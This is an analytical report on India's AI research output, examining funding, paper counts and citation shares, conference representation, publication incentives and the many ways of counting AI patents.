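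One criticism of India's research spending is that the money is delayed, and the budget record supports this. The science department's older figures show the same problem. Its budget rose 32% between 2022–23 and 2023–24, while its recorded R&D spending fell 11%. The two series cover somewhat different activities, but they should not have moved in opposite directions if the extra money was reaching researchers.

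The other complaint is that the money goes to the wrong things. Suri argued that the IndiaAI Mission had favoured chips and language models over data, talent and research. Sahdev went further and wrote that computing subsidies are poor value because computing gets cheaper every year anyway, whereas nobody else will collect data in India's many languages. He is right that datasets deserve more than 2% of the budget. But students need computing for experiments now, and researchers at the leading laboratories use more of it every year, so waiting for prices to fall would leave Indian researchers further behind.

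Basic research is the area most clearly short of money. Central government institutions spent 151.6 billion rupees on it in 2021–22 and 151.7 billion in 2023–24, a fall after inflation, while India's total R&D spending grew by a quarter. The new innovation fund will not correct this, because it finances later stages of work.

India spends too little on university research in general, but for AI the bigger constraint is currently slow and badly directed spending. The government could partly address both problems by using some of the IndiaAI Mission's computing budget, most of which is still unspent, to give university groups free GPU-hours and money for staff. This would not take chips away from any company.

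## The number and influence of India's AI papers

Papers are the easiest research output to measure, because databases list them and later papers cite them. CSET's *Mapping India's AI Potential* ranked India fourth in the world by number of AI papers since 2010. But India's share of the papers that other researchers rely on most is far smaller than its share of all AI papers.

### How a paper counts as AI and as Indian

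Stanford HAI takes its yearly counts from OpenAlex, the database that Siraj and colleagues used to trace researchers' careers. HAI starts with English-language publications that OpenAlex labels as computer science. A program called the CSO Classifier then compares each title and abstract with a list of 15,000 computing topics. It looks first for exact matches, then for topics that the authors described in other words. It finds the latter using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings lie close together. Finally, it drops topics that don't fit the rest and adds the broader fields that the remaining topics belong to.

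This method misses some AI work and includes some that is hardly research. It can miss a paper on detecting crop disease with AI if the paper appears in an agriculture journal without the computer-science label. It counts a paper that runs a standard image classifier on new photographs, even if the paper contains no new method.

Other researchers choose AI papers by where they appear. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) counted 496,577 papers from 1990 to 2021 in 41 conferences and 139 journals. Stanford HAI's method gives a slightly higher total for 2023 and 2024 alone. A short list of leading conferences and journals leaves out the smaller ones where many Indian researchers publish, so India's share depends heavily on the choice of method.

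OpenAlex assigns papers to countries by the authors' institutions, so work by Indians abroad counts for their host countries. It takes the institutions from the paper or infers them from the author's recent publications. Stanford HAI uses full counting, which gives one credit to each country on a paper, but its published shares add up to exactly 100%, so it must divide each country's credits by the total number of credits rather than the number of papers. The share of papers with at least one author in India is therefore somewhat higher than the published figure.

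### Why India's share may not have fallen

India's share of the world's AI papers was 9.22% in 2023, according to the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's report, and 7.55% in 2024, according to the 2026 edition. This looks like a drop of almost a fifth in one year.

Over the same period, however, the share of papers with no known country rose from 20.65% to 39.25%. OpenAlex cannot assign a paper to a country if the institution's name is missing or badly formatted and the author has published too little for it to infer the institution. Stanford HAI thinks the increase probably reflects changes in the coverage of these records.

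One way to correct for the missing data is to divide India's share by the share of papers whose country is known:

7.55 / (100 − 39.25) = 12.4%

| | Published share, 2023 | Published share, 2024 | Share of papers with a known country, 2023 | Share of papers with a known country, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.20% | 17.76% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.22% | 11.05% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| India | 9.22% | 7.55% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
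| United States | 9.20% | 7.29% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Rest of the world | 22.51% | 17.10% | 28.4% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 20.65% | 39.25% | – | – |

Every published share fell between the two years, including the rest of the world's, so no country can have gained the share India appears to have lost. After the correction, China's share is unchanged and India's rises slightly.

The correction assumes that papers with no known country come from each country in the same proportions as the others, which may be wrong. India's true share is above 12.4% if small Indian conferences supply poor records, and below it if the missing records come mainly from publishers that Indian authors rarely use. India's share would have fallen between 2023 and 2024 if Indian papers made up less than about 10.4% of the unknown group in 2024, not the assumed 12.4%. The correction is therefore a good reason to doubt the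 fall but weak evidence of a rise.

The two editions may not be fully comparable either. Stanford HAI said the American share fell by three percentage points, but the two editions show a fall of 1.9 points, so it may have revised its figures for 2023.

A separate count, *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), puts India's share of AI papers at 1.13% in 2000, 3.55% in 2010, 8.23% in 2015, 8.41% in 2020 and 9.84% in 2025. The last figure can cover only part of 2025 because the paper appeared that September. Between 2010 and 2015, China's share fell from 28.66% to 17.02%, which raised other countries' shares, but India's share of the papers from outside China also about doubled, from 5.0% to 9.9%.

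India's share of AI papers is probably between 10% and 12%. That is about twice its 5% share of research papers in all fields, as reported in *Global Research Pulse*, a study of Indian research by the publisher Springer Nature.

### Growth since 2015

The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research group at the Indian Institute of Science, reports the fastest growth. It searched Web of Science, a selective database of journals and conference proceedings, for Indian papers with AI-related keywords and found 869 for 2015 and 13,526 for 2024, an average growth of 36% a year.

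| Period | Papers in first year | Papers in last year | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | 869 | 2,869 | 35% |
| 2019 to 2022 | 2,869 | 10,861 | 56% |
| 2022 to 2024 | 10,861 | 13,526 | 12% |

The centre concluded that India's research capacity is still expanding. That is true, but growth has slowed sharply, which the ten-year average does not show. At 36% a year the number of papers doubles in a little over two years, and at 12% it takes about six. Stanford HAI's world total grew by about 13% a year between 2022 and 2024. The databases differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that India's output has recently grown about as fast as the world's.

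Part of the earlier growth may also come from changes in vocabulary. A researcher who called their work "pattern recognition" in 2015 might call similar work "deep learning" in 2022, and a keyword search would then find it.

Web of Science also leaves out 28% of India's 2024 papers across all fields, compared with 9% for the United States and 6% for China, according to *Global Research Pulse*. This is one reason the centre's 2024 total is lower than the roughly 19,500 papers implied by Stanford HAI's uncorrected share.

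### The universities that publish most

The Centre for Society and Policy found that the ten most prolific private institutions published more AI papers over the decade (10,727) than the ten most prolific public ones (8,717). The public ten are six IITs, the Indian Institute of Science and three other universities. The private ten include SRM, Chandigarh University, Lovely Professional University, BITS Pilani and two campuses of the Vellore Institute of Technology (VIT).

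The total for private universities may count some papers twice, because the list includes both Saveetha Institute and Saveetha School of Engineering, which is part of it. The centre warned that a joint paper counts once for each institution involved. Their lead is still plausible, because *Mapping India's AI ecosystem* (Cavaglioni, 2026) also names mostly private universities as the main producers. It ranks Chennai, where several of them are based, first among Indian cities by research output in 2025, ahead of Delhi and Bengaluru.

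The centre's figures suggest that India's AI research is spread widely, although the centre described a small number of institutions as the source of a large share of it. The top 20 institutions produced about a third of India's 56,641 papers, or less if any papers were counted twice, and the rest came from hundreds of other universities and colleges.

The centre also counted how many of each institution's papers are among the 10% most cited. Most of the large producers rank high on this measure too, including IIT Delhi, IIT Kharagpur, VIT Vellore and SRM. So do some institutions that are not among the largest producers: IIT Indore, the National Institutes of Technology in Patna and Kurukshetra, and two private universities, UPES and Symbiosis.

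A count of highly cited papers still favours universities that publish more. A university with 2,000 papers has 100 highly cited ones if the rate is 5%. A university with 500 papers and a rate of 15% has only 75, although its papers are typically more influential. IIT Indore and the other smaller producers on the list therefore probably have a higher proportion of influential work than the universities that publish most.

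### How often other researchers cite Indian AI papers

India's AI papers received 6.10% of the world's AI citations in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. Papers with no known country received another 7.54%. If those papers are excluded from both the citation and paper totals, a country's share of citations divided by its share of papers shows how often its average paper is cited, where 1 is the average for all the papers counted.

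| | Share of papers, 2023 | Share of citations, 2023 | Citations relative to papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.6% | 14.1% | 1.22 |
| Europe | 19.2% | 22.6% | 1.18 |
| China | 29.2% | 24.4% | 0.84 |
| India | 11.6% | 6.6% | 0.57 |

India and the United States had the same share of papers, but American papers received more than twice as many citations. India's citation ratio may be a little too low if the citation data include older papers, because India published fewer of those.

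Across all fields the gap is smaller. Indian papers from 2015 to 2024 received about 0.9 times the world average number of citations for their subject and year, according to *Global Research Pulse*, which uses data from Clarivate, the company that runs Web of Science. The yearly figure rose from 0.73 in 2015 to 0.89 in 2024. India ranked third in the world for highly cited papers from 2023, with 19,000 (5%) of the 386,000 that were among the 10% most cited in their fields. In applied sciences its share was 8%, second to China's 51%.

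These figures come from a publisher that has a reason to present Indian research favourably, because India is its second-largest source of submissions. But in the same data, only about 11% of India's papers reached the top 10%, the lowest rate among the ten countries with the most such papers. The rate was 17% for China and Britain and 15% for the United States.

India falls further behind among the most cited papers. Of its papers in all fields from 2015 to 2024, 0.62% received more than eight times the average number of citations, compared with an average of 0.94% for the G20 countries.

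Stanford HAI's annual list of the 100 most cited AI papers is the most selective in the field. Four of the 2024 papers had an author at an Indian institution, compared with 46 for the United States, 41 for China, 15 for Hong Kong and 14 for Australia. If India's papers were as likely as other countries' to make the list, India would have had about 12. In that case, chance alone would produce four or fewer less than 1% of the time.

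The list also uses full counting, so an Indian institution may have led each of the four papers or supplied one author among dozens. Papers from 2024 are still gathering citations, so the list will change. A rise from four papers to six next year would mean little.

### Papers at the leading conferences

AI researchers often send their best work to conferences instead of journals. The most prestigious include NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where specialists review submissions without being told who wrote them and reject most of them. A country's share of the accepted papers is therefore a measure of quality that doesn't depend on citations.

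India does worse on its share of papers at leading conferences than on citations. The startup accelerator Change Engine studied ten such conferences in AI and data engineering. India contributed 1.4% of the papers from 2018 to 2023 and ranked 14th, according to The Wire's *India ranks far below US, China in AI research*. The United States contributed 30.4% and China 22.8%.

The number of Indian papers at these conferences also grew more slowly than the leading countries' totals, by 15.5% a year between 2014 and 2023 compared with 20% to 30%, The Wire reported. If the total number of papers grew by 20% a year, India's share shrank by almost 4% a year.

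Change Engine estimated that Indian output would have to grow by at least 40% a year to reach a 5% share in five years. That looks too low. India's share would have to grow by 29% a year to rise from 1.4% to 5% in that time. Growth of 40% in Indian papers is therefore enough only if the total number of conference papers grows by less than 9% a year. If the total grows by 20% a year, Indian output must grow by 55%.

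The newest evidence shows no sign of a sudden improvement. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) examined the authors' institutions for every paper NeurIPS accepted in 2025. American and Chinese institutions dominated, and the study also singled out institutions in Abu Dhabi, Singapore and South Korea, but none in India.

Conference attendance shows a similar gap. In 2025, 117 people from India attended ICLR, about 1% of participants, compared with 2,172 from the United States and 1,946 from China, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the problems of large AI conferences. Distance does not explain the difference, because ICLR was in Singapore that year, about as far from India as from China.

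Some Indian groups compete at this level. Deccan Chronicle's *IIIT-H's Research That's Headed To NeurIPS 2026* (2026) described work from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad that NeurIPS accepted for its 2026 conference. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2025, the leading conference on language processing, according to KIAC, an AI centre at the institute. These examples don't show whether India's share of such work has changed.

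### Conferences held in India

Many Indian researchers publish at conferences within the country. Sharma and Khurana (2025), in *Assessing Research Impact in Indian Conference Proceedings*, studied a series of conference volumes from Springer, *Lecture Notes in Networks and Systems*. India hosted 177 of the 570 conferences in the series, followed by Russia with 42. The Indian conferences produced 11,066 papers from 2019 onwards. The series covers AI along with other areas of computing and engineering, and they could not separate the AI papers from the rest.

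In April 2024, 64.5% of the papers had no citations in Scopus, a large research database, and another 17.5% had one. The average was 1.01 citations per paper, and some of those may come from the papers' own authors.

Some papers were too new to have many citations, since 23% of the total came from 2023. Scopus also counts citations only from publications in its own database. But age and coverage explain only part of the result. The 125 papers from a large data-science conference in 2021 averaged 1.56 citations almost three years later.

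Average citations differed surprisingly little by type of institution. Papers written entirely within national institutes, such as the IITs, averaged 0.92 citations, while those from private universities averaged 1.14 and those from colleges 0.81. National institutes supplied only about 8% of contributions. The most likely explanation is that their researchers send stronger work to more selective conferences and journals, and use the local ones for minor results or students' first papers.

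These conferences are not typical of Indian research. Only 18.6% of India's papers in Web of Science from 2015 to 2024 had no citations, close to the G20 average of 15.8%. Counting AI papers in a database with wide coverage, such as OpenAlex, adds thousands of Indian papers that almost nobody uses.

Local conferences still have some value as training. They give students practice in writing and presenting, and a student in a small college may have no other chance to meet researchers from elsewhere. A count of papers is a poor measure of this benefit.

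### Why universities reward volume

Sharma and Khurana suggested that the number of conferences has grown partly because Indian universities often favour papers indexed in Scopus when they evaluate staff each year. A lecturer with a heavy teaching load can meet this demand more easily with two quick conference papers than with one ambitious study that may fail. Organisers also have an incentive to hold conferences, because authors usually pay a fee to take part.

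Until 2022 the University Grants Commission also required doctoral students to publish a journal paper and give two conference presentations before they submitted a thesis. Many universities kept similar rules of their own. India has about 344,000 PhD students, so even a modest requirement like this creates large demand for places to publish.

University rankings add to the pressure to publish. The government's National Institutional Ranking Framework bases 30% of a university's score on research, mostly papers and citations. Students and parents consult the ranking, so a private university that depends on fees can gain income by publishing more.

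Citations can be inflated too. Suppose a university publishes 2,000 papers a year and asks authors to cite three papers by colleagues in each one. Its papers then receive 6,000 citations a year even if no outsider reads them. If all of these go to the previous year's papers, each gets an average of three, about three times the average that Sharma and Khurana found. Excluding authors' citations of their own work would not remove these, so a better test is to exclude all citations from the same institution.

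An announced change to the ranking framework will penalise universities that have many papers retracted, meaning withdrawn by journals because of serious errors or misconduct. According to *Global Research Pulse*, 0.1% to 0.3% of Indian papers are retracted, which would be roughly 200 to 600 of the 195,000 published in 2024. The penalty may deter fraud, but it does nothing about the much larger number of honest papers that add little. It may also make universities reluctant to ask journals to withdraw faulty papers.

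### Papers written with AI

The number of papers used to be a rough measure of research effort because each paper took weeks or months of skilled work. It is becoming a weaker measure because AI systems can now write a paper in hours, and some of what they produce is original.

The clearest sign comes from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (arXiv, October 2026) announced a temporary limit of two papers a month per submitter in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Despite the limit, submissions rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026).

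This affects national counts because Stanford HAI includes papers from such sites, which made up 24% of its total in 2024. Most of the recent increase came after that, so India's latest published figures contain less of it than the 2025 and 2026 figures will.

AI writing tools are unlikely to increase paper counts equally across countries, so they may change each country's share. Researchers who find English difficult gain more from these tools, and some of that gain is legitimate, since good results no longer go unpublished for lack of fluent English. Universities that reward volume also have more reason to produce papers in bulk. Both effects could raise India's share without any improvement in its research.

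Another problem is that a paper borrowing from existing work can look new to a reviewer who doesn't know the original. In a prize-winning paper, Gupta and Pruthi asked experts to check AI-generated research documents for plagiarism, and the experts judged that about a quarter had paraphrased or substantially borrowed existing work.

Large numbers of weak papers distort even some measures of influence. Suppose a field has 10,000 papers, of which 1,000 are in the top 10% by citations. If researchers publish another 10,000 papers that nobody cites, the top 10% grows to 2,000, and 1,000 ordinary papers join it without gaining any citations. The top 100 does not change, because its size is fixed. As AI-written papers multiply, India's presence in the top 100 and at selective conferences will therefore be better evidence of original research than its total number of papers or its share of the top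 10%.

### Whether citations are fair to India

A common reply is that citations favour rich countries and established networks, so India's low figures partly reflect its researchers' weaker connections. Researchers cite people they have met, and few Indian researchers attend conferences such as ICLR.

*Whose fairness?* (2026) found that American institutions took part in 389 papers on bias in AI and Indian institutions in 25, more than those of any other under-represented region. The most frequent partnerships were between the United States and Britain, Canada, Germany and China. Indian researchers were first authors on 20 of India's 25 papers, so they usually led their own projects, but they had few of the foreign contacts that spread a paper's reputation.

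Indian papers with foreign co-authors tend to be cited more. In Sharma and Khurana's data, joint papers by Indian and foreign authors averaged 1.44 citations, compared with 0.97 for papers by Indian authors alone. Across all fields, *Global Research Pulse* puts citations of India's joint papers at 1.4 times the world average, compared with 0.9 for all its papers. Between 23% and 36% of Indian papers had foreign co-authors over the decade, so the rest must have averaged about 0.6 to 0.75 times the world average. The difference can't be attributed to network effects alone, because it would also appear if foreign researchers chose to work with India's strongest groups.

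Subject matter also affects citations. Pruthi and other Indian researchers presented a study at ACL 2025 on whether language models reproduce Indian stereotypes, a question that matters to hundreds of millions of people. A study of American stereotypes would probably be cited more, because more AI researchers work on American data. Counts based on English-language papers are similarly biased against research published in Indian languages, though little AI research appears in them.

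These objections explain some of India's deficit but probably not most of it. If researchers tend to cite their compatriots, India should benefit, since it writes a tenth or more of the world's AI papers. India's share of papers at the leading conferences is lower than its share of citations, even though reviewers there do not see authors' names. A lack of money for computing and travel may keep some good Indian work out of those conferences, but the indicators are meant partly to measure whether India has the means to do and present research.

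Sharma and Khurana's comparison with foreign authors cannot show whether weak networks explain the low citation counts of Indian papers. Papers written only by foreigners at the Indian conferences averaged 1.09 citations, hardly more than the Indian ones, but most of those foreign authors came from countries such as Bangladesh, Iraq and Vietnam, which also lack strong networks. A better test would compare Indian and American papers on the same topic, accepted by the same conference in the same year. If the Indian papers still received far fewer citations, networks would be a likely cause. Adjusting citation counts for this would not change India's low share of accepted papers.

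## What India's AI patents count and how fast they are growing

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention in the granting country, usually for 20 years. Most patent offices grant one only after an examiner accepts that the invention is new and not obvious. Patent records therefore provide an official check on novelty and the owner's name, which counts of papers lack.

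India's two best-known AI patent figures differ widely and measure different things. India has filed more than 86,000 AI-related patents since 2010, according to the UNESCO assessment that CADE described. Stanford HAI credits India with about 530 AI patent grants in 2024, or 0.40% of the world total.

### One invention, several counts

Suppose two engineers in Bengaluru and a colleague in California, all employed by the same American company, invent a way to run speech recognition on cheap phones. The company's Indian subsidiary files an application at the Indian Patent Office in January 2021. If the company files in other countries within 12 months, examiners there will also compare the invention with what was public before the Indian filing date. It files in the United States and at the European Patent Office in January 2022.

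The Indian office publishes an application 18 months after the first filing, or sooner if the applicant pays for early publication. Until then the application is secret, so counts for the latest two years are usually too low. Publication does not mean approval, and the office examines an application only on request. Since 2024 applicants have had 31 months to request examination, instead of 48. An examiner then searches for earlier inventions and sends objections, the applicant answers them or narrows the claims, and the office grants or refuses the patent. If nobody requests examination, the application lapses, but the statistics still count it as a filing.

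Suppose the American office grants a patent on an invention in 2023, the Indian office in 2025 and the European office in 2026. That one invention now has three applications and three grants, so statisticians group them into a patent family.

Sources credit a patent family to a country in different ways. Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026), which uses CSET's data, counts applications and credits each family to the place of first filing. Stanford HAI counts only granted patents and credits each family to the office that granted it first. *International priority patent families granted, by technology and selected country or economy* (2026), from the American statistics agency NCSES, divides each family according to where its inventors live. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of Europe's position in AI patenting, reports grants both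 by the applicant's country and by its parent company's country.

| Counting method | Source that uses it | Credit for the speech-recognition invention |
|---|---|---|
| Place of first filing | Our World in Data | India |
| Office of first grant | Stanford HAI | United States |
| Inventors' residence | NCSES | Two-thirds India, one-third United States |
| Applicant's country | *Owning the Intelligence* | India, because the subsidiary applied |
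| Parent company's country | *Owning the Intelligence* | United States |

### How 86,000 filings and 530 grants fit together

UNESCO's figure almost certainly comes from Nasscom's *Patent Pulse 2025* (2025), which counted 86,000 AI patent applications filed in India between 2010 and 2025. Only 63% of them, about 54,000, originated in India, and another 17% were first filed in the United States. Saying that India filed 86,000 patents therefore wrongly counts about 32,000 applications from abroad as Indian.

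Stanford HAI's figure of 530 covers one year instead of fifteen and includes only inventions whose first patent came from the Indian office. An invention granted a patent in the United States in 2022 and in India in 2024 counts for the United States, whether the company is American or Indian. The figure is therefore a poor count of Indian inventions.

The two numbers are compatible after adjusting for these differences. Nasscom counts about 5,700 applications a year, about 3,600 of them from India. According to Entrepreneur India's *Rise of Indian AI IP*, 13% of AI applications in India have led to a grant so far. Applying that rate to the 3,600 gives roughly 470 grants a year, close to Stanford HAI's 530.

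The close match is partly luck, because the sources define AI differently. Stanford HAI searches titles and abstracts for AI terms and adds patents with certain classification codes. Nasscom's category is broad enough to cover more than a quarter of all technology patents filed in India. Nasscom also classes 28% of the AI filings it counts, about 24,000 applications, as generative AI. A United Nations report found only 1,350 generative-AI inventions from India, according to Outlook Business' *Why India is Falling Behind in the Race for AI Patents*. The UN figure is older and leaves out foreign inventions, but those differences cannot plausibly explain an 18-fold gap, so much of what Nasscom counts as generative AI would not qualify under a stricter definition.

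Apeejay News' *India's AI patent grant ratio remains low despite surge in filings* cites Nasscom for a "grant ratio" of 0.37%, and GreyB's *India Patent Trends* (2026) repeats it, but the figure is probably mislabelled. If 0.37% of 86,000 applications had succeeded, India would have granted 318 AI patents in fifteen years, fewer than Stanford HAI found in 2024 alone. Apeejay News also gives success rates of 1% for educational institutions and 40% for companies, and an overall rate below both would require a great many failed applications from individuals. The 0.37% is probably India's share of the world's AI grants in 2023, since its share in 2024 was 0.40%.

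Even a correct grant ratio would make India look worse than it is, because many applications are too recent to have a decision. Nasscom found seven times as many AI filings in 2021–2025 as in 2010–2015. Unless there were more filings in 2016–2020 than in 2021–2025, applicants filed at least 40,000 of the 86,000 applications in 2021 or later.

### Did India's share of AI patents fall from 8–10%?

NITI Aayog's 2025 roadmap for AI jobs, citing the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's report, puts India's share of the world's AI patent grants at 8–10% in 2010 and under 5% in 2023. The 2023 share was near 0.4%, so "under 5%" is true, but a reader would assume a number at least ten times as large.

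The starting figure is almost certainly wrong. The world granted 3,866 AI patents in 2010, so a share of 8–10% would mean 310 to 390 Indian grants. *Owning the Intelligence* uses the same patent data as the 2025 edition and found 1,255 grants to Indian applicants from 2010 to 2023. That total counts patents by applicant instead of by patent office, and about 17% of the world's AI patents had no applicant information. Even so, it is hard to believe that a quarter or more of the fourteen-year total came in the first year, when few AI patents were granted anywhere.

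NITI Aayog's starting figure would also mean that India's grants had grown by only about 3% a year, from around 350 in 2010 to 530 in 2024, although filings multiplied. Stanford HAI's chart also has a line for Europe, whose share was 2.95% in 2024, so someone may have read the wrong line. India's share was well below 1% in 2023, and there is no sound evidence that it had halved.

### How fast India's patents are growing

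The number of AI patents granted worldwide rose 34-fold between 2010 and 2024, from 3,866 to 131,121, an average of 28.6% a year. India had 530 grants in 2024, and growing at the world's rate would have taken it there from about 16 in 2010, so its share rose only if it had fewer than that.

Stanford HAI draws India's yearly line but prints a number only for the last year. The rest of India's record has to come from related series:

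| Series | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI grants | 3,866 (2010) | 131,121 (2024) | 28.6% |
| World AI grants | About 121,200 (2023) | 131,121 (2024) | 8.2% |
| India's AI grants, if its 2023 share was 0.37% | About 450 (2023) | About 530 (2024) | About 18% |
| AI applications filed in India | Yearly average for 2010–2015 | 8.4 times as many a year in 2021–2025 | About 22% |
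| All patent applications filed in India | About 92,200 (2023–24) | 110,375 (2024–25) | 20% |

The last row uses figures from The India Forum's *India's IP Surge* (2026), which doubts the quality of many of the new applications.

India's share of the world's AI patents has probably risen a little recently, because world growth slowed to 8.2% in 2024. But that slowdown may depend on how AI is defined. The patent-data company IFI CLAIMS (2026) counted 107,279 AI grants worldwide in 2025, which is fewer than Stanford HAI counted for 2024 but 83% more than in 2022. That is growth of 22% a year, faster than India's estimated 18%.

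The number of grants also depends on how quickly the patent office works. Nasscom reported that the Indian office granted more than 100,000 patents of all kinds in the year to March 2024, three times as many as the year before. It granted more patents than it received applications because it was clearing a backlog. Some of the recent growth in India's AI grants therefore reflects faster processing of old applications, and that growth could slow when the backlog shrinks. Nasscom still considers the office short of examiners.

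### How long India would need to catch up

With about 1.45 billion people, India had 0.04 AI grants per 100,000 inhabitants in 2024, compared with 4.68 in the United States and 14.31 in South Korea. These rates reflect where companies file and how patent offices work more than how much each country invents. The American rate includes foreign companies that received their first grant in the United States. Germany's rate is only 1.30, partly because many German companies use the European Patent Office. Luxembourg has the second-highest rate in the world, 12.25, from about 80 patents, and its office does not check whether inventions are new. But India's rate is so low that no change in the method would bring it near America's.

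The United States has 30 times as many AI grants as India in total and 128 times as many per head. If the ratio is R and India's count grows by g a year while America's grows by u, the number of years India needs is

t = ln R / ln((1 + g)/(1 + u))

| India's growth a year | Years to match the US total, if the US stays level | Years to match the US rate per head, if the US stays level | Years to match the US rate per head, if it grows 5% a year |
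|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 51 | 104 |
| 20% | 19 | 27 | 36 |
| 30% | 13 | 18 | 23 |
| 40% | 10 | 14 | 17 |

The calculation holds both populations constant. It is reasonable for now to assume that the American patent count stays level, because IFI CLAIMS found that US AI patent grants had fallen about 7% since 2023.

At its recent growth rate of around 20% a year, India would match the American total in the mid-2040s and the American rate per head in the early 2050s. Few countries keep up such growth for so long. South Korea's triadic patent families, a stricter measure, grew by 13.4% a year for eleven years, and at that pace India would need almost 39 years to reach the American rate per head. By Freeman's argument that a country's total matters most for its contribution to world knowledge, the mid-2040s date is the more relevant one. The total is also easier to match without better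 research, because a patent office can raise it by accepting weaker applications.

### The legal bar on algorithms

Section 3(k) of India's Patents Act bars patents on "a mathematical or business method or a computer programme per se or algorithms", so a researcher who finds a better way to train a neural network cannot patent the mathematics. An application has a better chance if it describes a technical result, such as a phone that recognises speech using half the memory. In 2019 the Delhi High Court held, in a case brought by the inventor Ferid Allani, that the law does not bar every invention based on a computer program and that examiners should consider an invention's technical effect.

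The exclusion pushes applicants towards patenting particular uses of AI. This may be one reason transport accounts for more than 70% of the AI filings in Nasscom's study, although the study's broad definition probably matters too. The exclusion also makes Indian patents least likely to cover general methods, the kind of AI research that other researchers most often build on.

Indian patent law explains only part of India's low numbers. European law also excludes computer programs "as such", and since 2014 American courts have rejected many software patents as abstract ideas. Indian companies can also seek patents in Europe and the United States. Stanford HAI found that the technical classes covered by India's AI patents overlap by close to 80% with those of American and Chinese ones, so the exclusion has not confined Indian inventors to unusual fields.

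### Why private universities file so many applications

In 2021 the government cut patent fees for educational institutions by 80%, giving them the same rates as startups and individuals. A university now pays about 1,600 rupees to file online and another 2,500 for early publication. The total of 4,100 rupees, about $45, is a ninth of a new doctoral student's monthly fellowship. Examination costs a further 4,000 rupees, and a good patent lawyer costs far more than these fees combined.

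The government's university ranking gives marks for published applications as well as granted patents, so a university can improve its position with applications that no examiner has seen. Entrepreneur India's account of AI patenting lists Lovely Professional University, Sanskriti University and the Chandigarh Group of Colleges beside Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software-services company. Indian applicants' share of AI filings rose from 53% in 2019 to 82% in 2024. The timing fits the fee cut, although interest in AI also surged after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

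At success rates of 1% for institutions and 40% for companies, a university would need 1,000 applications to obtain as many patents as a company gets from 25. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because universities' applications are newer on average, so more of them still await a decision, and some fail because nobody pays a professional to answer the examiner. But those reasons alone can't explain a difference of 40 to 1. The trade association Nasscom warns in *Rising Patent Filing in India*, a post on its site, that filings are not a true measure of innovation unless one also looks at grants.

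Universities outside India can be major patent holders. In the data behind *Owning the Intelligence*, educational institutions make up 2.9% of the world's AI patent applicants but hold 18.3% of the grants, and six of the top 20 applicants are Chinese universities. Chinese universities have also had incentives to patent in bulk, but they do obtain grants.

### Work done in India and patented by foreign companies

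India's count can also be too low, because it misses much of the work that foreign companies' research teams do there. Indian law requires people who live in India to file there first or get official permission to file abroad. Companies routinely get permission, so a team in Bengaluru can file its first application in the United States. Some of the 17% of Indian filings that began in the United States may therefore describe work done in India, though most probably describe American inventions whose owners also want protection in India.

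Comparing AI patent counts by the applicant's country and by the parent company's country does not reveal this foreign ownership. *Owning the Intelligence* found 1,255 AI grants to applicants in India and 1,287 to companies with an Indian parent between 2010 and 2023. If foreign companies regularly applied through their Indian subsidiaries, the second count would be much lower than the first. The most likely reason the two are close is that foreign parents usually apply in their own names, so their Indian teams' inventions are missing from both counts.

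Counting by inventor includes the patents that people in India invent for foreign owners. On that basis, NCSES credits India with 954 international AI patents in 2024, about 80% more than Stanford HAI's 530. No published figure gives grants to Indian applicants for that year, but if their 1,255 grants were spread over time like the world's, they received roughly 300 to 500 in 2024, depending on how one treats patents with no recorded applicant. Foreign owners would then hold half or more of the AI patents that people in India invent. The estimate is rough because the two sources may define AI differently, but it suggests that ownership is a bigger problem for India than the ability to invent.

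The Indian-owned patents are also concentrated in a few hands. The 1,255 grants belong to 291 applicants, with an average of 4 each and a standard deviation of 27. A spread that wide means the largest holder must have more than 160 grants. India's count therefore depends heavily on the patent strategy of a few organisations.

### Whether patents measure original research

An examiner checks whether an invention is new, but not whether others later use it. Citations from later patents give some evidence of use. An AI patent may also contain no new AI. One of Stanford HAI's examples, a Chinese patent from 2022, covers a system that uses machine learning to allocate computing resources among online services. Such a system can be new and useful even if it relies on existing machine learning methods.

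China is the clearest example of a country whose share of AI patents exceeds its share of citations. It accounted for 74% of the world's AI grants in 2024, but its patents received about 30% of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010, compared with 52% for American patents. About 44% of Chinese AI patents remained uncited, compared with 19% of American ones. Part of this difference arises because a larger share of China's patents are recent and have had less time to be cited.

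Dividing total citations by total patents in *Owning the Intelligence* allows a comparison that includes India:

| Applicant's country | AI patents, 2010–2023 | Citations received | Citations per patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1,609 | 24,474 | 15.2 |
| United States | 80,371 | 1,147,971 | 14.3 |
| Germany | 6,971 | 48,699 | 7.0 |
| Japan | 36,436 | 212,548 | 5.8 |
| India | 1,255 | 7,039 | 5.6 |
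| South Korea | 38,054 | 125,618 | 3.3 |
| China | 220,463 | 651,202 | 3.0 |

Patents owned by Indian applicants are cited nearly twice as often as Chinese ones. Indian applicants hold about 0.30% of the patents and receive 0.29% of the citations, so their patents are cited about as often as the world average, whereas Indian AI papers receive little more than half the average. This is most likely because organisations are more selective about what they patent than what they publish. An Indian university can publish a paper at almost no cost, but few organisations carry an application through to a grant, and those that do tend to choose inventions they expect to use.

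The comparison is limited because China's huge output lowers the world average, and India's citation total is so small that one patent with 227 citations accounts for 3% of it. Inventors also cite their compatriots' patents more than foreign ones, which favours countries with many patents over India. US law requires applicants to disclose the earlier inventions they know of, so applications filed there contain more citations, which benefits patents well known in the United States. Stanford HAI notes that researchers dispute the link between citations and technological importance.

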